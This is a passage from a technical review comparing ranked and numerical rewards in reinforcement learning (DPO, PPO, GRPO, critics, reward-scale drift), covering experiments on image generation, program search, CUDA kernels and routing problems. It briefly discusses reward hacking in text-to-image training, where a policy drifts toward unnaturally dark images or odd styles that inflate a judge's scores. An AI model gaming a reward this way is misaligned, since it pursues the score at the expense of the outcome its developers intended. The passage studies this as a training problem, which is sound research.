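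To separate the judge from the ranking, Wang, Li and colleagues trained another version that kept UnifiedReward. It compared the scores of every pair of images and used each image's win rate as the reward. GenEval is a second test of how well images match their descriptions, and the last column is an automatic rating of visual appeal:

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
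| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Converting scores into win rates accounts for 0.70 of the 5.84-point gain on UniGenBench (12%) and about a quarter of the gain on GenEval. The rest comes from the pairwise judge. Wang, Li and colleagues still call relative comparison the key stabilising factor, because the conversion alone greatly reduced the drift toward unnaturally dark images. Ranks may have prevented that failure, while the better judge did more for the final scores.

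Ranks probably help because they limit the effect of outliers. If an odd visual style occasionally earns an inflated score, training on ranks reinforces that style less than training on the numerical scores would.

The experiment measures reward hacking, not the effect of scale drift. The reward models stayed fixed, no version had a critic, and multiplying UnifiedReward's scores by 100 would have left the updates essentially unchanged, with or without the conversion.

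A further test shows that win rates remain useful when some judgements are wrong. When Wang, Li and colleagues randomly reversed 10% of the pairwise judgements, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Shrinking rewards can produce much noisier labels. In the earlier example, a fixed measurement error left only 51% of them correct. With eight images per group, pairwise judging increased the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

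### Ranked programs in evolutionary search

Program search seems well suited to ranked rewards because early discoveries can be much larger than later ones. *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) presents EvoTune, a system in which a language model writes Python programs for three optimisation problems. The system scores the programs, stores them in a database and puts good ones into later prompts. At regular intervals, it trains the model with DPO on pairs of programs ranked by score.

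EvoTune forms its pairs from outputs for the same prompt. It divides the working programs into a better half and a worse half, then randomly pairs programs from one half with programs from the other. It also pairs working programs with failed ones. Reward sizes still have some effect, because the system drops pairs in which the better program scores below a moving threshold.

The table compares this method with FunSearch, an earlier approach that runs the same kind of search without training the model. The problems are packing items into bins, planning routes and fitting blocks onto a grid. Each figure is the average gap from the optimum for the best 50 programs, over ten runs, after the model had written 22,400 programs. Lower is better, and gaps are comparable only within a row.

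| | Llama, search only | Llama, EvoTune | Phi, search only | Phi, EvoTune | Granite, search only | Granite, EvoTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins | 4.35 | 3.73 | 3.60 | 3.12 | 3.33 | 3.18 |
| Routes | 2.565 | 2.554 | 2.583 | 2.551 | 2.534 | 2.504 |
| Blocks | 0.148 | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.105 |

EvoTune did better in all nine cases. This is good evidence that training on ranked programs helps the search, though it takes extra computation. The experiment did not include PPO, so the result is not evidence that DPO is more stable than PPO. Surina and colleagues chose DPO for its efficiency and simplicity, and expected PPO-style methods to need more computation.

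They tried one other training method, ReST-EM, which repeatedly fine-tunes the model on its high-scoring outputs. It performed worse than DPO and was more sensitive to its settings. Like DPO, ReST-EM has no critic, so this result is not evidence for or against value-based learning.

EvoTune would also be a weak test of critic lag. Each round of training starts from the original language model and uses programs from the whole search. If a critic also restarted each round, it would have no outdated predictions to unlearn. EvoTune also scores every program on a fixed set of problems, so the units of the score stay the same.

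Ranks also appear in search methods that do not use language models. *Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization with Order-Invariant Reinforcement Learning* (Goudet, Suire and colleagues, 2025) adapts GRPO to train small networks that propose solutions, using each solution's rank in the current population instead of its score. Across many benchmark problems, the method often performed best and avoided catastrophic failures. It also generates the parts of each solution in random order, which encourages variety, so these results do not show what the ranks contributed.

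### DPO and PPO for language models

The best-known kind of direct comparison between DPO and PPO changes more than the loss. PPO trains on fresh outputs from the current policy, while DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. A difference in results may come from PPO's fresh data or DPO's easier tuning rather than from the loss.

Wu and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by generating new pairs for DPO during training, and neither DPO nor P3O performed better on every task. Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) found that RLOO beat both PPO and DPO, which supports dropping the critic but not ignoring the size of rewards.

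More recent comparisons mostly use methods that generate groups of responses. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* compares PPO with GRPO, and GOPO compares GRPO with a rank-based method. These experiments are more useful here than earlier ones because they change fewer things at once. But all of this work kept the reward function and its scale fixed during training. The results therefore show which method performs better under ordinary conditions, which may not be the method that handles drift best.

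### Kernel optimisation with a critic

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a language model to write faster kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Kernel speed-ups vary enough to make reward size a practical problem. They compared two rewards while keeping the critic, which no other experiment in this section did.

One reward was the raw speed-up over PyTorch's compiler, or −1 if the kernel was incorrect. The other had only four levels: −1 for an incorrect kernel, 1 for a correct one, 2 for one more than 5% faster than ordinary PyTorch, and 3 for one that also beat the compiler by more than 5%. The four levels preserve a rough order and discard most information about size. The table also includes a run in which Dai and colleagues did not train the critic before starting PPO:

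| | Correct | Faster than the compiler | Average speed-up over the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, four-level reward | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11× |
| Raw speed-up as reward | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25× |
| Four-level reward, untrained critic | 98.6% | 50.9% | 1.00× |

The four-level reward has a built-in advantage in the middle column because its top level rewards almost exactly what that column measures. The last column is more informative because it measures the size of the speed-up, and the four-level reward discards most of that information. A kernel twice as fast as the compiler received no more reward than one that was 6% faster, yet using this reward with PPO still raised the average speed-up from 1.25 to 2.11.

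Dai and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer outliers and less bias toward kernels that are easy to speed up. Both problems reflect differences between tasks rather than changes over time. Average speed-ups rose only about threefold from the original model to the final one, compared with a 500-fold change in ACE.

The untrained critic failed to learn meaningful predictions even though every reward lay between −1 and 3, and training eventually collapsed (the figures come from the last test before the collapse). A critic can therefore make a PPO run fail without any drift in the reward scale, so a collapse alone is weak evidence that the scale caused it.

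Other work on kernels reduces the influence of large speed-ups without ranking them:

- *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses the logarithm of the speed-up and stops rewarding improvement beyond 16 times.
- *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) uses a logarithm in a tree search, so a hundredfold speed-up counts as 4.6 and a twofold one as 0.69.
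- *AMDKernelVault* (2026) squares the logarithm and caps this part of the reward at 1.5, which a kernel reaches when it is four times as fast. Changing the cap made little difference.

Taking the logarithm of the speed-up also gives some protection against drift. Multiplying every speed-up by $c$ adds $\log c$ to every reward, and subtracting the group mean removes that constant. A change of scale would therefore not affect a method such as RLOO trained on uncapped logarithms, which would still distinguish a small improvement from a large one. A critic would have to learn the new constant, but a hundredfold rise in speed-ups would shift its target by only 4.6. Squaring the logarithm removes this protection, because a change of scale then shifts the rewards of fast and slow kernels by different amounts.

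Unlike work that compresses numerical rewards, *daVinci-kernel* (2026) includes the raw speed-up in its reward and uses a leave-one-out baseline, so its updates still grow with the speed-ups.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the critic and the reward sizes separately while returns change by orders of magnitude. The table shows what the closest comparisons changed:

| Comparison | Critic | Reward sizes | Large change in scale during training |
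|---|---|---|---|
| ACE and PPO | Only PPO has one | Only PPO uses them | Yes, about 500-fold |
| Preference Optimization and REINFORCE, Pan and colleagues | Neither has one | Only REINFORCE uses them | Differences shrink, by an unstated amount |
| GOPO and GRPO, Choi and colleagues | Neither has one | Only GRPO uses relative sizes | None imposed |
| Four-level and raw rewards, Dai and colleagues | Both have one | Four levels discard most | About threefold |
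| Pop-Art and an ordinary critic on Atari | Both have one | Both use them | Yes, in some games |

Atari experiments have covered large changes in scale, but they used normalised and unnormalised critics, not ranks. Experiments on ranks have mostly used fixed reward models and methods without critics. A direct comparison of ranks and numerical rewards under drift may exist elsewhere, particularly in games, where scores grow as a policy improves. Without one, the claim that ranking is more stable under drift rests mainly on algebra and ACE.

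### A controlled test

A good test would impose the drift, because natural drift depends on how well a method learns. In ACE, for example, a policy that chooses better experiments also makes its own rewards shrink faster, so two methods in the same task can face different amounts of drift. An imposed schedule gives every method the same change. If $s$ is the true score of an attempt, the training program would receive

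$$r = c(t)\,s$$

where $c(t)$ is a positive factor that changes during the run. The experimenter would always evaluate the policy on $s$.

Routing problems would suit a first version of the experiment. Route lengths are exact and take little computation, and a network can produce many solutions to the same problem. Each group of solutions needs at least three different scores, because with only two, group normalisation and ranking use the same information.

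The methods should cover different combinations of critic and reward size:

| Method | Learned critic | Use of reward sizes | Expected effect of changing $c(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a raw critic | Yes | Full | Outdated predictions, larger or smaller critic updates |
| PPO with Pop-Art | Yes | Full | A shorter lag |
| PPO trained on ranks | Yes | None | None |
| RLOO | No | Full | Larger or smaller policy updates |
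| Group normalisation | No | Relative sizes within a group | None, until $\epsilon$ matters |
| Standardised ranks | No | None | None |

PPO trained on ranks is the least familiar of these methods and perhaps the most useful. The program would rank several solutions to one problem, convert the ranks into rewards between 0 and 1, and train ordinary PPO on them. The average reward in each group is always 0.5, so the critic's target at the start of a problem stays the same. If this method performed as well under drift as a critic-free method trained on ranks, while PPO on raw rewards failed, the failure would come from giving the critic raw reward sizes, not from having a critic.

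Each PPO version should be run with and without advantage normalisation, because normalisation hides part of the critic's error. Comparing runs with $\lambda$ at 1 and at 0.95 would show how much harm comes from extra noise and how much from biased estimates of later rewards. A separate DPO run on hard labels could test DPO's fading weights, but DPO uses a different loss, so it is a poor substitute for standardised ranks.

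The schedules should include a constant scale, a sudden hundredfold rise, a sudden hundredfold fall and a gradual 500-fold fall like the one in ACE. The experimenter should repeat the gradual fall at several speeds, because a critic may adapt to a slow change but not to a fast one.

All methods should get the same tuning effort at a constant scale, and their settings should then stay fixed. Advantages should start at the same average size, to avoid the problem in GOPO's comparison. The optimiser, problems and number of solutions should also match. For each method, the main result would be

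$$D = S_{\text{constant}} - S_{\text{drift}}$$

where $S$ is the average true score over a run. This measures the damage that drift causes, so a method does not look robust merely because it learns faster under all conditions. Ten or more runs per setting would give some idea of how much $D$ varies by chance.

Even with identical settings, the policies would soon produce different solutions. A preliminary test that takes less compute can avoid this by holding the data fixed. The experimenter would save one batch of solutions and their true scores, calculate each method's next update from those scores, and calculate it again with the scores multiplied or divided by 100. Comparing the direction and size of the two updates would show the immediate effect of the scale change. Full training runs would then show how long the effect lasts.

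These schedules cannot distinguish ranks from group normalisation, because both cancel changes of scale. To tell them apart, the program would have to distort the scores while preserving their order, for example by making them all positive and raising them to a power that grows during training.

A final version should include measurement noise, because multiplying exact scores makes the test too easy for ranks. Real measurements are less exact. *CUDA-L1* (2025) found significant variation in the running time of identical kernels and identifies this noise as a threat to stable training. Its remedies include taking medians and rounding speed-ups toward 1. In the routing test, the program could add a random error $\eta$ of fixed size after changing the scale:

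$$r = c(t)\,s + \eta$$

As $c(t)$ falls, the error grows relative to the true differences. Ranking and group normalisation would both keep producing full-size updates from increasingly random labels. RLOO's advantages would shrink until they were mostly noise, and without Adam its updates would shrink too. The clean and noisy versions could therefore favour different methods, and a real task with falling rewards may resemble either.

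## What is lost when reward sizes are discarded

A ranking records only the order of outcomes, so changes in the reward scale don't affect it. This also means that training treats an outcome that is slightly worse than the alternative the same as one that is disastrously worse.

### Winning more often and earning more

Suppose a task has a safe option that always returns 10 and a risky option whose return varies between attempts. The table compares two possible risky options with the safe one:

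| Risky option | Average return | Chance of beating the safe option |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble: 11 nine times in ten, otherwise −100 | −0.1 | 90% |
| Long shot: 9 with probability 0.95, otherwise 1,000 | 58.55 | 5% |

Most hard labels rank the gamble above the safe option, although its average return is lower, and rank the long shot below the safe option, although its average return is far higher. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that picks each option half the time, the DPO loss on these pairs is lowest when the policy's choices match the win rates. The policy would then take the gamble 90% of the time and average about 0.9, whereas always taking the safe option would give 10. It would take the long shot 5% of the time and average about 12.4, whereas always taking it would average 58.55. More data would not help, because every label is a correct comparison of two returns.

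Group normalisation leads to the same mistake. About 66% of groups with four attempts at the gamble and four at the safe option contain no disaster, and in those groups each attempt at the gamble gets an advantage of +1. A single disaster inflates the standard deviation used to scale the rewards, so the gamble's average advantage in that group is only −0.37. Over all groups, the average advantage is about +0.52 for the gamble and about −0.74 for the long shot. Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation gives the gamble −5.05, which has the right sign. The division that protects GRPO from drift can therefore change the objective it optimises when returns are random.

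A program can reduce the problem by ranking averages over several attempts. The safe option beats the gamble more than half the time once each average covers at least seven attempts, and the long shot beats the safe option more than half the time once each average covers at least fourteen. Rarer disasters or jackpots would require averaging over more attempts.

Labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model contain some information about reward size, but counting wins can still give the wrong answer. With the returns above as rewards, a Bradley-Terry judge would favour the gamble in about 66% of comparisons. If all rewards were ten times smaller, the figure would be 47%, because the judge would often choose 10 over 11 but still almost never choose −100 over 10. A change of scale could therefore reverse what the policy learns. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*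 (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms that find a nearly optimal policy from random labels whose probabilities depend on hidden rewards. It also shows that a unique optimal policy may not exist when preferences between attempts are deterministic.

Comparing options by which wins more often can fail to identify a best one. Suppose three options each return one of three values with equal probability. The first returns 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second in five of nine comparisons, the second beats the third in five of nine, and the third beats the first in five of nine, although all three average 5. Such cycles can occur between options with random outcomes even when a single score ranks the individual outcomes consistently. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes a solution from game theory, which is to choose at random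 between options using a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) explains that some criterion of this kind is necessary when only an order of outcomes is available, because there are no numbers to average.

A judge can also compare decisions instead of results. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests this in simulated delivery tasks where entering certain cells gives a high or a low reward with equal probability. It compares two models of the judge, one whose labels depend on the rewards an attempt happened to collect and one whose labels depend on regret, meaning how much worse the choices were than the best available ones. With noisy labels, learning from regret came close to the optimum in all ten tasks under each of four reward settings. Learning from collected rewards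 did so under three settings but in none of the tasks under the fourth. Labels based on regret don't depend on luck, but a program needs good value estimates to compute regret, so it again faces the problem of training a critic.

### When each output has one fixed score

The conflict largely disappears if the same output always gets the same score, as when a route is scored by its length. The output with the highest score then wins every comparison and has the highest return, so always choosing it, if the policy can, is optimal by either standard.

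Some policies can't freely choose the output with the highest reward, because a network's parameters link the probabilities of different outputs and raising one may also raise another. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three outputs, whose Bradley-Terry rewards are 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and allows only policies that choose the worst output exactly twice as often as the best. Choosing the worst two thirds of the time and the best one third gives an average reward of 0.73. Always choosing the middle output gives only 0.69, but it beats the mixed policy in 50.5% of comparisons with random labels and would win 67% with hard labels. Average reward and win rate can therefore favor different policies when the choice of policy is constrained, even if the rewards are fixed.

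Compromises between tasks are more common, since one network usually has to learn many tasks. In the two-state example, reducing the error rate from 10% to 5% gains 0.01 in state A and 0.1 in state B. REINFORCE gives state B more weight accordingly, while a ranked loss initially weights both states equally. With enough capacity and training, both methods can learn the best action in every state. If capacity or training is limited, ranking may devote too much of it to choices that barely affect reward.

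### Near ties

Reward differences of 0.01 and 10 produce the same hard label. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two pairs of solutions and a temperature of 0.05. In the first pair, the rewards differ by 10 and the policy gives both solutions almost equal probability. In the second, the rewards differ by only 0.01, but the policy's log-probability for the better solution is 50 lower than for the worse one. The loss weights are 0.50 for the first pair and 0.92 for the second, so the trivial mistake gets almost twice as much correction as the important one.

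Measurement noise also determines the ranking in many close pairs, as in the earlier example of a gap that shrinks 500-fold. Training on such pairs mostly adds noise, because their labels get the same weight as reliable ones.

Group normalisation has a similar weakness when all the scores are close. Suppose four equally good attempts have a true score of 5, but the program measures 5.02, 4.99, 5.00 and 4.99. Their advantages are +1.63, −0.82, 0 and −0.82. Attempts that really scored 25, −5, 5 and −5 would get exactly the same advantages. A leave-one-out baseline gives the attempt measured at 5.02 an advantage of only +0.027, compared with +26.7 for the attempt that scored 25.

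Reward sizes can help to select useful training pairs, but a measure that relies on them too heavily also magnifies scoring errors. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a reward model scored an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model being trained (the policy) favoured the correct answer by 5.5. A measure of how far the policy's margin is from the reward gap would rate this pair at 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and so give priority to a false label. Huang and colleagues instead subtract the absolute size of the policy's margin from that of the reward gap, which lowers the rating to 0.7, below the new average of about 1.3. In an early test with two language models, training on the 40% of pairs that this measure rated highest gave better results than choosing pairs by the reward gap or the policy's margin alone.

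### Weighting preferences by the reward gap

Zhang and colleagues proposed Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization to put the size of the reward gap back into the pairwise loss. The basic version multiplies the loss on each pair by

$$\omega = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{r_w - r_l}{\bar\Delta + \epsilon}$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average reward gap in the batch, $\lambda$ sets how much the gap counts (a different quantity from PPO's $\lambda$), and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. In the example with gaps of 10 and 0.01, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ gives weights of about 2 and 1. The corrections become 1.00 and 0.92, so the important pair now gets slightly more.

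Their main experiments use a second version, which adds the loss for the reverse preference with a weight of 1. This gives each pair a finite best margin:

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{r_w - r_l}{\bar\Delta + \epsilon}\right)$$

With temperature $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the best margin is about 8.1 for an average gap and 0.1 for a gap one hundredth as large. Near ties therefore stay nearly tied in the policy, whereas plain hard labels would keep pushing them apart. When all solutions have equal probability, the constant parts of the two directions cancel, and the update is proportional to the REINFORCE update with a group-mean baseline, divided by the average gap. The method therefore resembles a normalised policy gradient.

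They tested it on problems in which the policy also has to choose what to include, so rewards vary more between solutions. In the orienteering problem, a traveller collects prizes within a limited distance. The prize-collecting travelling salesman problem also counts the cost of the route, and has a stochastic version with uncertain prizes. In the knapsack problem, the policy fills a bag of limited capacity with valuable items. The table gives average scores at the training size and on problems with 1,000 places or items, without further training:

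| Problem and size | Policy gradient (POMO) | Unweighted preferences | Weighted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orienteering, 100 (higher is better) | 33.150 | 33.259 | 33.285 |
| Orienteering, 1,000 | 79.3 | 41.2 | 99.6 |
| Prize-collecting, 100 (lower is better) | – | 5.982 | 5.977 |
| Prize-collecting, 1,000 | – | 26.9 | 24.5 |
| Stochastic prize-collecting, 100 (lower is better) | – | 5.983 | 5.977 |
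| Stochastic prize-collecting, 1,000 | – | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Knapsack, 200 (higher is better) | 57.623 | 57.629 | 57.629 |
| Knapsack, 1,000 | 254.5 | 147.5 | 253.5 |

On problems of the size used in training, weighting made almost no difference. On larger problems, it usually helped a lot, most clearly in orienteering and knapsack, where the unweighted policy did much worse than POMO. Unweighted preferences were slightly better on the stochastic problem with 500 places (16.56 against 16.60). Training was also less steady without the weights. In orienteering, the best of several solutions to each problem stayed good, but the average quality of the solutions fluctuated.

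POMO beat the weighted preference method on knapsack problems with 500 and 1,000 items, but lost with 2,000. It also won at three of four sizes on capacitated vehicle routing. Both comparisons used POMO models that other researchers had already trained. For routing, POMO had trained for 30,500 epochs and the weighted method for 4,000. The comparisons therefore don't show which objective is better for the same amount of training.

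It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the gap weight, because the main version adds the reverse preference too. A test of different settings includes a run of this version with $\lambda = 0$, supposedly without reward weighting. But at $\lambda = 0$, the published loss weights both directions equally and contains no information about which solution is better. Yet the run scored 32.29 on orienteering with 100 places, close to the 32.82 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and above the 32.12 for $\lambda = 1$. The run may have used a different loss from the published formula, so it is not a reliable baseline. A test that isolates the gap weight would add only that weight to the ordinary one-direction loss.

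Zhang and colleagues prove only that the difference between the weighted update and the policy gradient is at most proportional to the average mismatch between their coefficients on each pair. The proof requires pairs from the current policy and leaves out the reverse-preference term. They write that the connection "does not establish strict superiority, improved expected return, or convergence". Because the bound compares a raw reward gap with a normalised one, it can become very loose when the rewards are large.

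### BOPO's ratio inside the sigmoid

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BOPO*, use reward sizes differently in a method for routing and scheduling. For solutions with costs $g_w$ and $g_l$, where lower is better, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{g_l}{g_w}\,m\right)$$

The margin $m$ is the difference between their average log-probabilities per step. The cost ratio is inside the sigmoid, so it affects both the size of the update and how quickly the update fades:

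$$\frac{g_l}{g_w}\,\sigma\left(-\frac{g_l}{g_w}\,m\right)$$

At a margin of zero, a pair with a ratio of 2 gets twice the weight of a pair with a ratio of 1. Above a margin of about 0.88, it gets less weight than the other pair. A weight outside the sigmoid, as in Zhang and colleagues' basic version, has the same relative effect at every margin. The ratio also has little effect when two solutions are close in quality. Route lengths of 7.8 and 8.0 have a ratio of 1.026, which changes the initial weight by less than 3%.

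The ratio made a small difference on job-shop scheduling, where the policy assigns the steps of many jobs to machines. With 512 solutions per problem, the ratio reduced the average excess over the best known completion time from 13.2% to 12.9% on one benchmark, from 7.6% to 7.5% on another and from 2.4% to 2.3% on a third.

The choice of pairs mattered more. BOPO sorts its solutions, takes a sample spread evenly over the ranks and compares the best with each of the others. In a separate test on the first benchmark, this gave an excess of 13.3%. Comparing all the sampled solutions with each other gave 14.1% with the same number of pairs, and using only the top solutions gave 15.6%. Liao and colleagues attribute the last result to a lack of clear differences in quality. If that is right, a program can reduce the harm from near ties by choosing pairs from distant ranks, without using reward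 sizes. But distant ranks don't guarantee a large gap in quality, since all the solutions may be almost equally good.

### How much invariance remains

Both methods give up part of the protection that hard labels provide. The table shows whether the update stays the same when all the scores in a batch change in the same way:

| Method | Add a constant | Multiply by a positive number | Apply any strictly increasing function |
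|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight by normalised gap | Yes | Yes, apart from $\epsilon$ | No |
| BOPO's cost ratio | No | Yes | No |

Adding 100 to costs of 10 and 20 reduces their ratio from 2 to about 1.09 but leaves reward gaps unchanged, so Zhang and colleagues' weights stay the same. Multiplying all rewards by 100 also leaves the weights unchanged, because every gap and the average gap grow by the same factor, which cancels.

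Applying a strictly increasing function to the rewards can change the normalised gaps enough to reverse an update. Suppose four equally likely solutions score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the program later reports 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 instead. With the original scores, Zhang and colleagues' main version makes the third solution more likely, because its leads over the two worse solutions add up to 3 and it trails the best by 1. With the new scores, it makes the third solution less likely, because the leads add up to 1,890 and the deficit is 9,000. Hard labels would still raise the third solution's probability, because the ranking is unchanged.

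The method is also vulnerable when rewards drift in only some tasks, because $\bar\Delta$ is averaged over the whole batch. If only state B's rewards rise a hundredfold in the two-state example, the average gap rises from 1.1 to 100.1, and with $\lambda = 1$ the weight for state A falls from 1.18 to 1.002. This does little harm in the basic version, since the weight never drops below 1. In the main version, the constant part of the weight pulls the margin towards zero and only the excess over 1 trains the policy to rank choices, so learning in A almost stops. Averaging the gaps separately for each task would prevent this, but would also remove the information that choices in B matter more. BOPO compares two costs from the same task, so a change of scale within one task cancels out.

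### Credit for individual steps

A hard label applies to a whole attempt and doesn't show which steps made it better or worse. If an attempt fails because of one bad move out of ten, a pairwise loss lowers the probability of all ten moves, except any that the better attempt also made. Good moves will also appear in winning attempts, so these errors can average out, but that takes more data.

A good critic can identify the move. If it predicts an 80% chance of success before the move and 10% afterwards, the temporal-difference error for that move is −0.7, while the errors for most other moves are near zero. If the reward for success then drifts from 1 to 100, an outdated critic still gives the move −0.7, although the move now lowers the expected reward by 70. The loss of step-by-step credit comes mainly from dropping the critic, since RLOO and GRPO also usually give one advantage to a whole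 response. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a comparison of two attempts as weaker feedback than a score for each, but proves the same guarantee for both on the number of attempts needed to learn.

A step-by-step score fitted to preferences is not necessarily a substitute for a critic. If the scores of four steps must add up to 4, then 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, 0, 0, 0 explain a label equally well. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. They trained networks to predict advantages from comparisons of short segments of behaviour, then used the predictions either step by step or summed over each segment. With 500 preferences, both types of network they tried reached a 78% success rate using whole segments, compared with 67% and 63% using single steps.

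Giving every action in a segment equal credit suited this data, because each segment came from one of four policies of different skill, so good actions tended to occur together. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that equal credit works less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions. A critic that learns from observed rewards has more information than these networks, which were trained only on labels for whole segments.

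### Ties and stale pairs

When all attempts at a task tie, hard labels produce no update because there is no preferred attempt to learn from, and group normalisation produces none either. PPO can still produce an update because it compares each attempt's reward with its critic's prediction. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the critic predicts a 5% chance of success, every failure has an advantage of −0.05, provided PPO uses actual returns and does not normalise the advantages. The update makes the failed outputs slightly less likely but does not indicate which outputs would succeed.

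A change of reward scale leaves the labels of stored pairs valid, but the policy may stop producing the outputs they compare. The DPO loss depends on how the policy's relative preference between two outputs has changed from the reference, not on how likely either output is. A pair of bad outputs that the policy now almost never produces can therefore still get the starting weight of 0.5. Training on that pair wastes updates on outputs the policy has already learned to avoid, and Zhang and colleagues' link to the policy gradient no longer holds.

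WPO, a variant of DPO, compensates for stale data by weighting stored pairs by how likely they are under the current policy. ACE and Pan and colleagues instead sample new pairs during training, which avoids stale data more directly but requires generating and scoring new attempts throughout the run. PPO has the same requirement, so ranking saves computation on data only when old pairs remain useful.
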